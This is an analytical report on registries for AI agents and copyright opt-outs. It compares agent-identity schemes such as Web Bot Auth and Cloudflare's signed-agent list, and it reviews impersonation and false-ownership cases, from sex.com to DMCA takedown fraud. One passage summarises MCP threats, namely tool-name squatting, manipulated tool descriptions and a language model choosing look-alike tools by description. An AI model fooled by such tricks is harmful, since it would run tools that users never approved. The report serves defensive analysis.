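Larkfield's card could give a contact address, the agent's purpose and how many requests per second to expect. It could also state whether a user triggers each visit and whether the agent obeys robots.txt. The card must contain the exact address the website fetched it from, so a copy of Larkfield's card on another domain would be invalid.

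A valid card proves only that whoever controls its address published it. Under the draft's security section, websites must not treat the card's claims about the agent's purpose, request rate or obedience to robots.txt as verified behaviour. Larkfield could give a genuine contact address but falsely promise to obey robots.txt, and its card would look the same as an honest one.

Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that malicious people may register things that are not theirs. For example, a card can point to keys stored elsewhere, including another operator's. To prevent this, the set of keys should include a proof for each key, made with the matching secret key, that the key's holder agreed to publish it there. Websites should ignore any key without one.

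A website that uses the registry also has to fetch data from addresses that strangers chose, and a hostile address could direct the website's server to a system inside its own network. The draft recommends that websites limit how many cards they fetch from one registry and follow the precautions in the signing protocol, which include blocking private network addresses.

Under the IETF draft, the registry's operator "should" sign the list. In IETF drafts, that word allows exceptions, so an unsigned list can still comply. A signature would show that nobody had altered the list since it was signed, but not that the operator had checked any of the entries. The draft also sets no test for admission, leaving that to whoever keeps the list.

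If a registry lists only addresses, a dishonest operator can do less harm. The operator could add bad agents or drop good ones, but could not substitute its own key for Larkfield's, because websites would still fetch the key from Larkfield's domain. The draft also lets an entry contain a whole card, including its keys. A website that relied on such an entry would lose this protection unless it required separate proof of the domain.

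Because a website downloads the whole list, the registry's operator also cannot see which agents visit it.

### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Cloudflare already keeps a list of approved agents, which is unusually influential because many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare. In August 2025 it introduced a category called signed agents. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that operators apply through a form, sign their requests with Web Bot Auth and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first group consisted of ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose and two companies that run browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare said its enterprise customers would soon be able to set rules for signed agents as a group.

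A place on this list proves more than a plain Web Bot Auth signature, because Cloudflare has accepted the operator's application, but it does not identify the person who directs the agent. A signature from Browserbase, for instance, can identify Browserbase without identifying its customer. According to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025), Amazon plans to give each customer of its AgentCore browser service a separate key so that websites can tell them apart. Larkfield could still qualify for the list, because Cloudflare sees how an agent behaves towards websites but not what its operator later sells to a data broker.

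Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports the signing standard but objects that Cloudflare now decides which agents websites trust. He reports that operators must reach a minimum volume of traffic to be listed, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. New agents could be unable to reach that minimum if websites block agents that aren't listed.

The programmer Jordi Montes objects more broadly, calling the programme an allowlist for the open web and asking for "protocols, not gatekeepers". He has an interest here, since he built a payment service for agents. The journalist Mathew Ingram, who writes The Torment Nexus and quotes Montes in its article *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, still takes the point seriously. He recalls that Cloudflare stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum he describes as a host for vicious trolls, although Cloudflare's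 chief executive called that decision dangerous for an infrastructure company to make.

Cloudflare replies that anyone can write, host and import a list of agents. A university could publish one for research crawlers, and a website could use it with or instead of Cloudflare's. Cloudflare built a demonstration in which an ordinary web server reads several lists at once. In a later post, *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni call the company "one option, not the whole stack", but they also write that it "sits in the middle of all of this by design".

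The reply addresses the worry that Cloudflare will own the format, but it does much less about the influence Cloudflare gets from the websites that already use its network. Larkfield's honest competitor could appear on ten independent lists and still fail to reach a website whose owner relies on Cloudflare's categories. Most owners will probably keep the default, because comparing lists takes time. Adding lists also weakens security, since a website that admits agents from any of several lists is only as strict as the least strict one.

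Nemethi and Montes base their case on Cloudflare's power. Neither names an honest agent that Cloudflare wrongly refused, but their case is still strong enough to justify an appeal process and published reasons for refusals.

### Other ways to divide registration and checking

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the NANDA Index and a proposal called Agent Root each give the job of checking to somebody different.

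| System | Who may register | Who checks | What Larkfield's valid entry would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | An organization, for its own agents | The organization's administrators | The agent belongs to Larkfield's directory |
| NANDA Index | Companies, governments and individuals | Outside authorities that sign claims about agents | A named authority signed a claim about Larkfield and has not withdrawn it |
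| Agent Root | Agents and domain owners | A registry that the root has approved | Larkfield passed an approved registry's check and holds the listed key |

Entra Agent ID is useful for keeping track of a company's own agents. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry appear in the directory automatically, as Singh and colleagues describe, so an entry does not mean that anyone reviewed the agent. Larkfield's administrators could control what its agent may access, but they work for the company that sells the passport numbers, so an outsider learns little from their approval. When Singh and colleagues wrote in 2025, connections between different organizations' directories were still planned.

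For each agent, the NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI) Index stores a small signed record that points to a longer document about the agent. Outside authorities sign the claims in that document. A trade body might truthfully certify that Larkfield is a licensed ticket seller without examining how it handles passport numbers. The certificates often last less than five minutes, so an authority could withdraw its support much faster than a Web Bot Auth operator can retire a stolen key. Singh and colleagues favour this design, but several of them work on NANDA, and their comparison does not test any of the systems against attacks.

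Agent Root copies the hierarchy of the domain name system. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the China Internet Network Information Center, propose it in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. A root approves registries and announces when one has been compromised. The registries enrol agents, and separate services copy their records and answer searches. If an agent has a domain, the registry uses DNS to check who controls it. For other agents, the registry can rely on the platform that hosts them or review the organization behind them. A relying party can ask for stronger proof, such as an entry in a transparency log, a record of registrations that outsiders can inspect.

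In the Agent Root prototype, registration took 58 milliseconds on average. That is fast for a busy registry, but too short for a person to review an agent or for a serious test of its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe outputs, and recommend monitoring agents after registration.

In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) argue that agent registries also need evidence of what an agent can do and a record of whether it is still fit to use. Their prototype attaches evidence to a particular version of an agent, so a test of Larkfield's version 1.2 would not count as evidence for version 1.3. It also keeps a permanent log of changes in an agent's status, such as deprecation or revocation, and its searches take that status into account by default. So far they have reported how well searches find suitable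 agents, but not how well the registry resists fraud. Tests could show that Larkfield's agent books the right train, but finding the passport sales would take an audit of the company's records.

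## Impersonated claimants

Impersonation succeeds when a registry records a claim under the name of a person or organization that never made it. The registry can usually catch this fraud by contacting the named claimant at an address it held before the claim. If a stranger registers as Ines Varga, for example, she can tell the registry that she made no such claim. The same check does not expose a false ownership declaration, because a man who registers Varga's picture under his own name can truthfully confirm that he sent the declaration.

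### A letter about sex.com

In 1994 the entrepreneur Gary Kremen registered sex.com with Network Solutions, then the only registrar for .com names. He put the name under his business, Online Classifieds, and listed himself as the contact. According to Judge Kozinski's 2003 appeal decision in *Kremen v. Cohen*, Stephen Cohen, who had been in prison for impersonating a bankruptcy lawyer, then sent Network Solutions a forged letter in which Kremen's company supposedly gave Cohen the name. Network Solutions transferred it without contacting Kremen. When Kremen complained, the company told him it was too late to undo the transfer.

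Network Solutions could have caught the fraud using Kremen's details, which were in its own records. Instead, it relied on a letter that Kozinski considered suspicious on its face.

Cohen built a lucrative pornography business on the domain name. A federal court ordered him to return it and to pay $65 million, including $25 million in punitive damages. The Register's *epic battle finally ends* (2004) dates the transfer to October 1995 and the judgment to April 2001, so the correction took about five and a half years. Cohen had moved his money offshore and fled, so Kremen tried to recover his losses from the registrar.

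Two of Kremen's claims against Network Solutions failed on appeal. He had no contract with the company because he had paid nothing, and its agreement with the National Science Foundation, which funded the registrations, gave registrants no rights they could enforce. His claim for conversion, the wrongful disposal of someone else's property, survived. Copies of the opinion also circulate as *Kremen v. Network Solutions, Inc* (2003), and its reasoning on conversion has three steps:

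1. A domain name is property. It is clearly defined, its holder alone decides where it leads, and registering it stakes a legitimate claim to exclusive use.
2. Conversion can apply to property that nobody can touch. California law requires at most some connection to a document, and the database that links domain names to computers counts as one.
3. Conversion does not require fault. A registrar that gives away a name because of a forged letter is in the same position as a corporation that gives away someone's shares because of one.

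The lower court had worried that liability would force Network Solutions to adopt more rules and charge higher fees. Kozinski replied that more rules did not seem like a bad idea, since the existing ones had allowed this. He added that few depositors would want a bank to lower its fees by doing without security guards.

The appeals court only revived the conversion claim against Network Solutions and sent the case back, although The Register wrote that it had found the company guilty. VeriSign, which had acquired Network Solutions, settled in 2004 before a trial for an undisclosed amount. The Register put it between $10 million and $20 million, and *Sex Site Settles with VeriSign* cites insiders who said about $15 million. Kremen's legal bill was an estimated $5 million.

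The letter may not have led Network Solutions to change the record. The Register reported that, according to evidence Kremen's lawyers gathered after the appeal, Cohen had persuaded an employee over the phone to change it, and Network Solutions might have concocted the letter later to weaken Kremen's case. The case settled, so no jury tested this. In both versions, the company changed the record without asking the contact listed in it. Requiring the company to message Kremen first could have prevented the change in either version, whereas a stricter rule about letters would have helped only if Cohen had used one.

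After this case, a registrar under California law can no longer assume that its customer will bear the loss from a forgery. The ruling may not help Varga, though. She keeps her copyright whatever a registry records, so an operator that wrongly changed her entry could argue that it had not given away any property. If registration were free, she might also have no contract to sue on. A publisher who lost its namespace in a tool registry would have a stronger claim, because a namespace resembles a domain name. One holder controls it, and it determines which program an agent reaches.

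### Certificates in Microsoft's name

A code-signing certificate links a cryptographic key to a software publisher's name, so that a computer can show its user who published a program. On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign issued two such certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there (Microsoft, 2001).

VeriSign's procedure should have prevented this. Computerworld's *VeriSign issues fraudulent Microsoft certificates* reports that VeriSign had to call a specified representative of the company before issuing certificates of this class. VeriSign would not say whether that call was the step that failed. eWeek's *Questions linger after VeriSign breach* reports that a VeriSign vice president blamed human error for a certificate going out before vetting was complete, and said the mistake affected two certificates out of 500,000. CERT/CC, which coordinates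 responses to security flaws, also attributed the problem to VeriSign's failure to authenticate the recipient.

An error rate of one in 250,000 would be excellent if the errors were accidental, but an impersonator chooses which name to use, and this one chose the name on most of the world's personal computers. An opt-out registry has the same problem. If it checks identities correctly 99.99% of the time, the remaining errors will probably be concentrated on the claimants most worth impersonating, such as a picture agency with millions of photographs.

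In a statement quoted in Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates* (2001), VeriSign said it discovered the fraud during routine screening. VeriSign told Microsoft in mid-March, and Microsoft warned the public on 22 March, more than seven weeks after VeriSign issued the first certificate.

VeriSign revoked both certificates, but computers could still accept them because its code-signing certificates omitted the address of its revocation list. Microsoft had to write an update for every version of Windows released since 1995. The update stored a list of revoked certificates on each computer and made Internet Explorer check it. Microsoft released it within a week of the warning, but customers had to install it, and some had to install it again after upgrading Windows.

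When Microsoft announced the problem, it had no evidence that anyone had used the certificates, according to a report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News. Windows also limited the danger by trusting certificates individually rather than by name. Even a user who had always accepted Microsoft's programs would have seen a warning before running one signed with a false certificate, although the warning would have named Microsoft as the signer. An agent that only compared the publisher's name with a list of approved companies would have run the program without any warning.

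VeriSign promised technical controls and more manual checks, and Microsoft built the revocation fix into later versions of Windows. The phone call would probably have been a good enough identity check if VeriSign had waited for it.

### An old address for .mobi contact records

The impersonator in the VeriSign case got past a check that somebody failed to finish. In 2024, security researchers found that GlobalSign, another certificate authority, was completing a check every time but using information from the wrong source.

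The check used WHOIS, a public lookup service for the contact details listed for domain names. An authority would look up a domain's contact, email that person and treat a reply as proof of control. The check was therefore only as reliable as the WHOIS server that supplied the contact.

Identity Digital, which runs the .mobi ending, moved its WHOIS server to a new address. Murphy (2024) reports in *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires* that the old address expired in December 2023. Researchers at the security company watchTowr registered it and found that GlobalSign's systems were still sending queries there. Anyone who controlled the old address might have been able to obtain certificates for other people's .mobi domains. According to SC Media, the researchers stopped before completing a verification, so they never obtained a false certificate.

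GlobalSign corrected the problem quickly once it knew. Bonjean (2024), in *GlobalSign*, the company's incident report, gives the times:

| Time after the first warning | What GlobalSign did |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | Stopped issuing certificates for .mobi domains |
| 7 hours | Switched to the current .mobi server |
| 18 hours | Finished checking its .mobi certificates and found none wrongly issued |
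| 45 hours | Turned off automated WHOIS checks altogether |
| Under 4 days | Revoked 264 certificates across 14 domain endings |

The revocations cover more than .mobi because GlobalSign also found outdated or inconsistent server addresses for other domain endings. It revoked the 264 certificates because it could no longer rely on the checks behind them, which is not evidence of fraud. Most of the burden probably fell on honest customers who had to replace their certificates.

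GlobalSign also admits that it was lucky. The first warning came from an Ars Technica journalist asking for comment, not from the researchers. Without that e-mail, an attacker could have read the published research and used the weakness before GlobalSign responded.

SC Media blames organizations that hard-code server addresses instead of consulting the list kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which it calls the only reliable source. GlobalSign first switched to that list, but then concluded that it wasn't reliable enough either. IANA gets the addresses from the operators of each top-level domain and cannot ensure that they keep them current. GlobalSign's view is more convincing because correcting the .mobi address would still leave the method dependent on addresses that may be out of date.

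The certificate industry reached the same conclusion within two months. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC080v3* (2024), 23 certificate authorities voted to phase out the method and one abstained. Apple, Google and Mozilla also voted in favour. From 15 January 2025, authorities could not use server addresses that they had stored for more than 48 hours. From 15 July, they could not use WHOIS contacts to approve certificates or reuse earlier approvals based on them. The Forum noted that few authorities seemed to depend on the method and that newer methods could benefit from checks made from several network locations. The low dependence probably made the vote easy, and a registry that used one check for most of its claimants would find that check much harder to give up.

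The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry has had weaknesses of the same general kind. It confirms publishers' identities through outside systems such as GitHub, and GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes two flaws in how it did so. In one, proof of a GitHub identity meant for one installation of the registry's software also worked at another, so a hostile installation could have published under someone else's GitHub name. The other concerned container images, a way of packaging software. The registry checked that an image belonged to the server listing it, but accepted the image if the outside host did not respond properly. With other types of package, the registry treated such a response as an error and refused the listing.

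The two flaws show that the registry can attach the wrong name to an entry even when GitHub identifies the user correctly, though neither is evidence that anyone was impersonated. Here the registry mishandled proof that could have been genuine, whereas in the .mobi case the outside information was wrong.

### A sender's name on a takedown notice

In 2024, Domtendo, a YouTuber with about 1.5 million subscribers, received a copyright takedown notice, purportedly from Nintendo's legal department, for a series of 43 videos about a Nintendo game. YouTube removed some of the videos and gave his channel two copyright strikes. A third would have ended the channel, according to Tubefilter's *A troll got a YouTuber’s Nintendo videos wrongly deleted* (2024).

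Domtendo noticed that the sender had used a personal address from a free e-mail service. He appealed, and YouTube restored the videos and withdrew the strikes. The sender then began writing to him directly, so he asked Nintendo, which confirmed that the address was not its own. YouTube had accepted the address as Nintendo's, and it declined to explain how the notice had passed its review.

Nintendo's reputation made the impersonation more believable. The company often sends genuine notices to people who make videos about its games, so YouTube and Domtendo had no reason to be surprised by another. Operators of opt-out registries should expect the same problem with large rightsholders, because a forged bulk refusal from a major picture agency would look as routine as a real one.

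Masson's *Bungie Receives DMCA Strike Against Itself?* describes a related case, in which someone posed as CSC, a company that protects the intellectual property of the game developer Bungie. The impersonator sent takedown notices against people who made videos about Bungie's game Destiny 2, and also against Bungie's own YouTube channel. YouTube needed to establish both that the sender was CSC and that CSC was acting for Bungie. The second was true, which may have made the first seem more plausible. Many photographers and musicians also use agents, so an opt-out registry will have to check both the sender's identity and the agent's authority. A simple check for contradictions might have helped in Bungie's case, because a company has little reason to demand the removal of videos from its own channel.

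YouTube says that more than 6% of the takedown requests sent through its public web form are probably false, and that the form attracts attempted abuse at ten times the rate of its restricted tools. Stronger identity checks probably explain only part of that difference, because YouTube also chooses who may use the restricted tools, and a company that could lose its account is less likely to cheat.

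YouTube told The Verge that it has teams working to detect abuse, but it would not say whether it planned to prevent another case like Domtendo's. Appeals can take weeks, according to Tubefilter, and creators can lose income in the meantime. Unlike the .mobi finding, the Nintendo case led to no announced rule change. One reason may be that YouTube's mistakes hurt creators, who have few other places to go, whereas browsers can stop trusting a certificate authority that makes mistakes.

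### "Stripe, Inc" and look-alike names

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll obtained an extended validation certificate for "Stripe, Inc", a company he had lawfully registered in Kentucky, separate from the large payments company Stripe. He spent $100 on incorporating it and $77 on the certificate, according to Willison in *Extended Validation is Broken*. Apple's Safari browser then displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the website's address, so visitors could not see which Stripe it was.

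The certificate named Stripe, Inc of Kentucky, and that company had asked for it, so nobody was impersonated in the sense used here. Carroll made no false ownership declaration either, because he was entitled to the name.

Carroll could still have deceived visitors by putting a copy of the payment company's login page on his website. The page and Safari's display would have misled them, even though the certificate was accurate. The authority had recorded enough to distinguish the two companies, including where each was incorporated, but Safari displayed only the company name, which was the same for both.

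Comodo CA, the certificate authority later renamed Sectigo, revoked the certificate anyway. The company's statement, *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, dates the revocation to March 2018. In a discussion on a Mozilla policy forum (Carroll and Sleevi, 2018), Carroll wrote that Comodo had issued the certificate at least four months earlier. Helme objects in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that Carroll had done nothing wrong and had met all the criteria.

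Helme is right about the rules, though Comodo's discomfort is understandable. A certificate that could help a fraudster had attracted public attention, and leaving it in place would have looked careless. But revoking it did not solve the problem, because by April 2018 another authority had issued a certificate for "Stripe, Inc" of Kentucky. Ryan Sleevi wrote in the forum discussion that this certificate fully complied with the rules for extended validation. Many honest companies also share a name with a bigger one, and if authorities revoked all their certificates, the largest company would in effect own the name everywhere.

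A look-alike name is one that its holder controls but that a relying party can easily mistake for someone else's. Tool registries create many opportunities for such mistakes. Suppose Larkfield, the invented ticket seller from the previous section, publishes its tool under larkfield.example. Somebody else could own lark-field.example and publish a ticket tool there. The registry's control check would correctly pass both publishers. If a marketplace then displayed only "Larkfield Tickets" and not the domain, it would repeat Safari's mistake.

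UpGuard, a security company, found many MCP server names that differed only in their capital letters or separators, and describes a risk in either way of handling them. If software treats "UpGuard" and "upguard" as the same name, it may confuse two publishers' servers without the user noticing. If it treats them as different, an attacker can register a famous brand's name in lower case.

A single registry could avoid much of this trade-off by comparing names at registration. It could refuse a new name that differs from an existing one only in capitals or hyphens, and still require an exact match when an agent looks up a tool. But that would not help with names in other catalogues, and it would sometimes turn away an honest publisher who arrived second. It would also reward an attacker who registered a brand's name before the brand's owner did.

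In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat impersonating a server and squatting on a tool's name as separate problems. They point out that the protocol does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust rests on a web address or a location on the user's computer. They say they included only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use, but their evidence for name squatting in actual registries is thin. It consists of community reports of manipulated tool descriptions, which is a different kind of deception. Laboratory tests of name collisions are better evidence that an agent can be fooled, but they do not measure how often this happens.

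Agents could be harder to fool than Safari's users, because a program can compare a tool's complete name with an approved one and detect a hyphen that a person would miss. But they could also be easier to fool if a language model chooses tools by their descriptions, because it may never make that comparison. The safest arrangement is for a person or an employer to approve the complete name once and for ordinary software to enforce it.

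### What stricter proof of identity costs

Carroll's experiment suggests that demanding more documents from claimants would be a weak defence against a determined deceiver, who can acquire a real company for $100. The person who deceived VeriSign was also willing to spend between $800 and several thousand dollars, according to eWeek. If the registry accepted only companies and Varga had to set one up, she would face similar costs just to refuse AI training.

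Stricter checks also require claimants to reveal more about themselves. An illustrator who publishes under a pseudonym may not want to send her passport to a registry, particularly if she chose the pseudonym because of harassment. If the registry's files leaked, she could not make her identity private again.

WHOIS had a version of this conflict because it was a public directory that certificate authorities also used to verify domain owners. Entrust's *Discontinuation of WHOIS-Based Domain Validation Method* (2024) explains that registrars hid many of the contact details after privacy laws changed, which made the records less useful for verification. GlobalSign's *Changes for using WHOIS provided email addresses to validate Domains* (2025) says the company sometimes worked around this by getting contacts from registrars' own websites. The January 2025 rule ended that practice too, after the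 industry decided it could not trust contacts obtained this way.

A permission registry can avoid part of the problem by keeping contact details private and using them only to contact claimants. A leak could still expose these details, so the registry should collect as little information as it can.

Protecting small creators' access is harder. YouTube's restricted tools are abused less partly because most people cannot use them, and a small creator whose work somebody has copied may have only the web form. Closing the form would stop many false notices but leave that creator with a slower way to complain. Similarly, an opt-out registry that admitted only collecting societies and large agencies would stop many false claims, but Varga could refuse AI training only by joining one of them.

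For tools, stricter identity checks are also less useful than they look. *Stars Don’t Save You*, TrendAI's study of 9,695 MCP servers, reports that verified servers had nearly as many security issues on average as unverified ones. TrendAI sells security products, but the result is plausible. With verification, users at least know who is responsible for a server.

Changes to existing records are much easier to protect than first registrations. If Varga already has a record, the registry can message her before changing it and wait for her answer. This takes her almost no effort and doesn't require a passport. It would probably have prevented the theft of sex.com, if Network Solutions' staff had followed the rule. But if Varga has never registered, the registry has no address on file for her. An impersonator who registers first will get the registry's messages, and Varga will look like the intruder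 when she tries to claim her own name.

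## False ownership declarations

A false ownership declaration is made by someone who uses their real identity but doesn't hold the rights they claim. Suppose Jonas Brandt, a stock photo dealer, registers Ines Varga's photograph of the flooded market under his own name, with his own key. The registry can confirm who he is, that he signed the claim and that he controls his company's website, but none of this shows that he owns the copyright. He may be lying, or he may have bought a print from Varga and believe that the copyright came with it.

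### Why nobody can look up the owner

To catch Brandt, the registry would have to contact Varga, whose name appears nowhere in his claim.

A permission registry has no authoritative list in which to look up a work's real owner. Copyright in Europe arises automatically, and Keller and Posth point out that no public record shows what is protected or who owns it. The US Copyright Office does keep a register, but registration is optional, so a work missing from it may still be under copyright.

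Ownership can also be divided or transferred. A song can have a composer and a lyricist with different publishers, plus a record company that owns the recording. A photographer can sell her copyright or leave it to her children. A claimant who owned a work last year may therefore have no right to it now, and the contracts and wills that record such changes are usually private.

More than one person may also be entitled to refuse AI training on a work. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion among copyright and technology specialists, describes a photographer's lawsuit in Hamburg against LAION, which had included his picture in a dataset for AI training. In remarks that did not decide the case, the court said that a picture library could declare an opt-out even though it held only a non-exclusive licence. The photographer appealed. If the court was right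 on this point, Brandt could properly refuse training on Varga's picture because she lets him sell copies of it, but he could not permit training unless her licence gave him that power. A registration form with a single box for "rightsholder" would not show whether the person registering can permit training or only refuse it.

Honest organizations make false declarations too. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files from approved rightsholders and automatically makes claims against the matches. In one case YouTube describes, a news channel submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file, and the system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. A talk show that submits a whole episode can also claim a film clip that it only borrowed. An opt-out registry that matches by fingerprint would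 spread such mistakes in the same way.

Royalty databases can catch some false claims by adding up the claimed shares. DDEX's *RDR-RCC explained*, which documents a messaging standard for the music industry, says that music companies can flag a recording when the shares total more than 100%, and each claimant then maintains, updates or revokes its claim. The check works only if the real owner has also made a claim. If Varga has never registered her picture, Brandt's 100% is the only claim, so the check doesn't flag it.

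### How a takedown notice works

The DMCA, the US law on takedown notices, has had to cope with this problem since 1998. It lets a service act on a claim of ownership without investigating it, and relies on later steps to correct mistakes:

1. The claimant sends a notice. Google's *Complaint* (2023), filed in a lawsuit over false notices, lists six required elements: a signature, the copyrighted work, the material to remove and where to find it, contact details, a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and a statement that the notice is accurate and that the claimant is authorised to act for the owner.
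2. The service checks that the notice is complete and promptly removes the material, so as to keep its protection against damages.
3. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. She has to give her name and address, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake.
4. The service forwards the counter-notice to the claimant.
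5. Unless the claimant goes to court, the service restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. YouTube gives claimants 10 business days to show that they have started a case.

In the claimant's notice, the penalty of perjury applies only to the statement that the claimant is authorised to act for the owner. It does not cover the accuracy of the rest of the notice or the claimant's belief that the use is unauthorised, whereas the person who posted the material does swear to her belief about the dispute.

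This narrow clause does cover a deliberate lie about ownership. If Brandt knew he had no rights in Varga's picture, he would commit perjury by sending a notice about it. But Varga could not prosecute him herself and would have to persuade a public prosecutor to take a case about one photograph.

### Why section 512(f) seldom deters

Under section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages, including legal fees, that result when a service relies on the false claim and removes the material. Both the service and the person whose material it removed can sue.

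The word "knowingly" is the main limit on this liability. *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004) concerned a website that advertised downloadable films. The film industry's trade association had complained about the site without checking whether it actually offered any. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the sender of a complaint has a good-faith belief if they actually believe the claim, even if a reasonable investigation would have proved it wrong.

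In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the same appeals court added a modest duty for copyright owners to consider fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, before sending a takedown notice. An owner who considers it and sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion is not liable. The case arose from a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, posted it in 2007, Universal had it taken down, and the parties settled in 2018.

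Neither ruling protects a claimant who knows he doesn't own the copyright. If Brandt invented his claim, Varga could win if she proved he knew it was false. If he really thought that buying the print gave him the copyright, *Rossi* would probably protect him, however careless he had been. The section does sometimes work. Google warns senders on its takedown form that one company paid more than $100,000 in costs and legal fees after targeting material that fair use protected.

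Since 2022, victims have also been able to bring these claims before the Copyright Claims Board, a US small-claims tribunal that costs much less than federal court. But respondents can opt out, and a deliberate fraudster has a strong incentive to.

Making a claim is much easier than contesting one. Brandt can fill in a form in a few minutes. To contest his claim, the other person has to understand the law, give her home address to someone who may be hostile, and accept the risk of a lawsuit in the United States. Even then, her material usually stays down for at least two weeks, which is long enough for a false claimant who only needs it gone for one.

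A registry could easily reproduce this imbalance. Downes, summarising the CommonsDB strategy paper, says that registering a work as open or public domain needs to be "cheap or nearly free". That is sensible for a museum registering a million old photographs, but someone filing a million false claims would pay just as little.

### How many notices are false

The best-known academic attempt to measure bad takedown notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. It examined a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that a public archive had collected over six months in 2013. Almost all of the requests concerned Google's web search. In about 4% of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed. About another 28% raised other questions about validity, such as a possible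 fair use or an incomplete notice.

A separate sample of requests to Google Image Search looked much worse. About 70% raised serious questions, but one person had sent more than half of them. Excluding that person's requests, the share was still over a third.

These figures do not measure false ownership declarations. A reviewer comparing a notice with a web page can see when the notice names the wrong film, but can rarely tell whether the sender owns the film it claims. The study is better evidence that large-scale notice systems produce many errors and few corrections. The services interviewed for it said that counter-notices were rare.

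Request volumes have since grown, and Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. That is about 160 a second, so nobody can research who owns the work named in each one.

YouTube's figures measure false ownership claims more directly, because its reviewers classify a request as abusive when they think it relies on a false claim of ownership. The table shows the figures from YouTube's transparency report for the second half of 2023.

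| Tool | Judged abusive | Otherwise invalid | Removals that led to a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool (limited access) | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise web form (limited access) | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

The rate for the public form has changed little since then and was again above 6% in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. It had been 8.6% in early 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. The drop could mean that fewer people make false claims, or that those who do have become more convincing.

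The table counts only the abuse that YouTube recognised. When a false claimant fools the reviewers, the request is counted among the successful removals, which made up 86.30% of requests through the public form. The enterprise form's 0.00% likewise shows only that reviewers caught almost no one lying, and a few trusted users could have lied undetected.

Counter-notices don't fill the gap. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of them to the claimant and rejected 75.8% because they lacked legally required details or didn't explain the sender's right to use the material. Some of the rejected senders had no case, but others may have had a good one and failed to put it in the required form.

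Content ID produces far more claims than all the other tools combined. In 2025 it made 2,502,941,368 claims on behalf of 4,454 active rightsholders. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of them and won about two-thirds of those disputes. TorrentFreak reports that 10,698 claims reached the stage where the claimant must sue or give up, and that fewer than 1% of these, about a hundred at most, led to a lawsuit.

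Some of the 99.49% of claims that went undisputed may be wrong, because an uploader may not object to a wrong claim. Uploaders who do object usually give up if the claimant rejects their dispute. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. More than half of the appeals that YouTube received in that period succeeded.

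A deeper problem with using disputes to measure false ownership is that the person who can file one may not be the rightful owner. If a fan posts a song and the wrong company claims it, the fan has little reason to object, since she does not own the song either. The musician has a reason to object but is not a party to the dispute and may never hear about the claim.

### T-shirts and Latin music

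Two court cases show what false ownership claims can earn and how hard it is to undo the damage.

In November 2023, Google sued two men it believed to be living in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. Google alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly belonging to rival sellers of printed T-shirts. It suspected them of targeting over half a million more. One retailer lost more than 35,000 addresses from Google's search results between August and December 2022. Google estimated that the retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million in sales, and that Google itself lost between $2 million and $3 million.

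The case partly involves impersonation, since the men used false names and sometimes posed as Amazon or Elon Musk. But they also made claims for companies that do not appear to exist. Contacting Amazon would have exposed the false claims made in its name, whereas the people behind an invented company can answer the message themselves and confirm the claim. Google would have had to check whether the company owned the designs, which the law did not require. Some notices contained obvious nonsense, such as "this is funny game" in the field for the company's name, which suggests that even a basic plausibility check would have caught a few.

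The defendants never responded, so the court granted Google a default judgment in September 2024 without a trial to test its allegations. The order in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) permanently forbids the men to send Google notices based on false claims of ownership or to create Google accounts. It awards no money. Google had asked for damages in its original complaint but later dropped that demand, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. Google took more than ten months to get the injunction, which may be hard to enforce abroad, and the two men can open accounts under new names.

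In the second case, Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez set up a company called MediaMuv, which falsely claimed more than 50,000 song titles on YouTube and collected about $23.4 million in royalties, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). This is a purer example of a false ownership declaration because MediaMuv was a real company that made the claims in its own name, and only its ownership of the music was false. The men did, however, support some claims with forged documents from artists.

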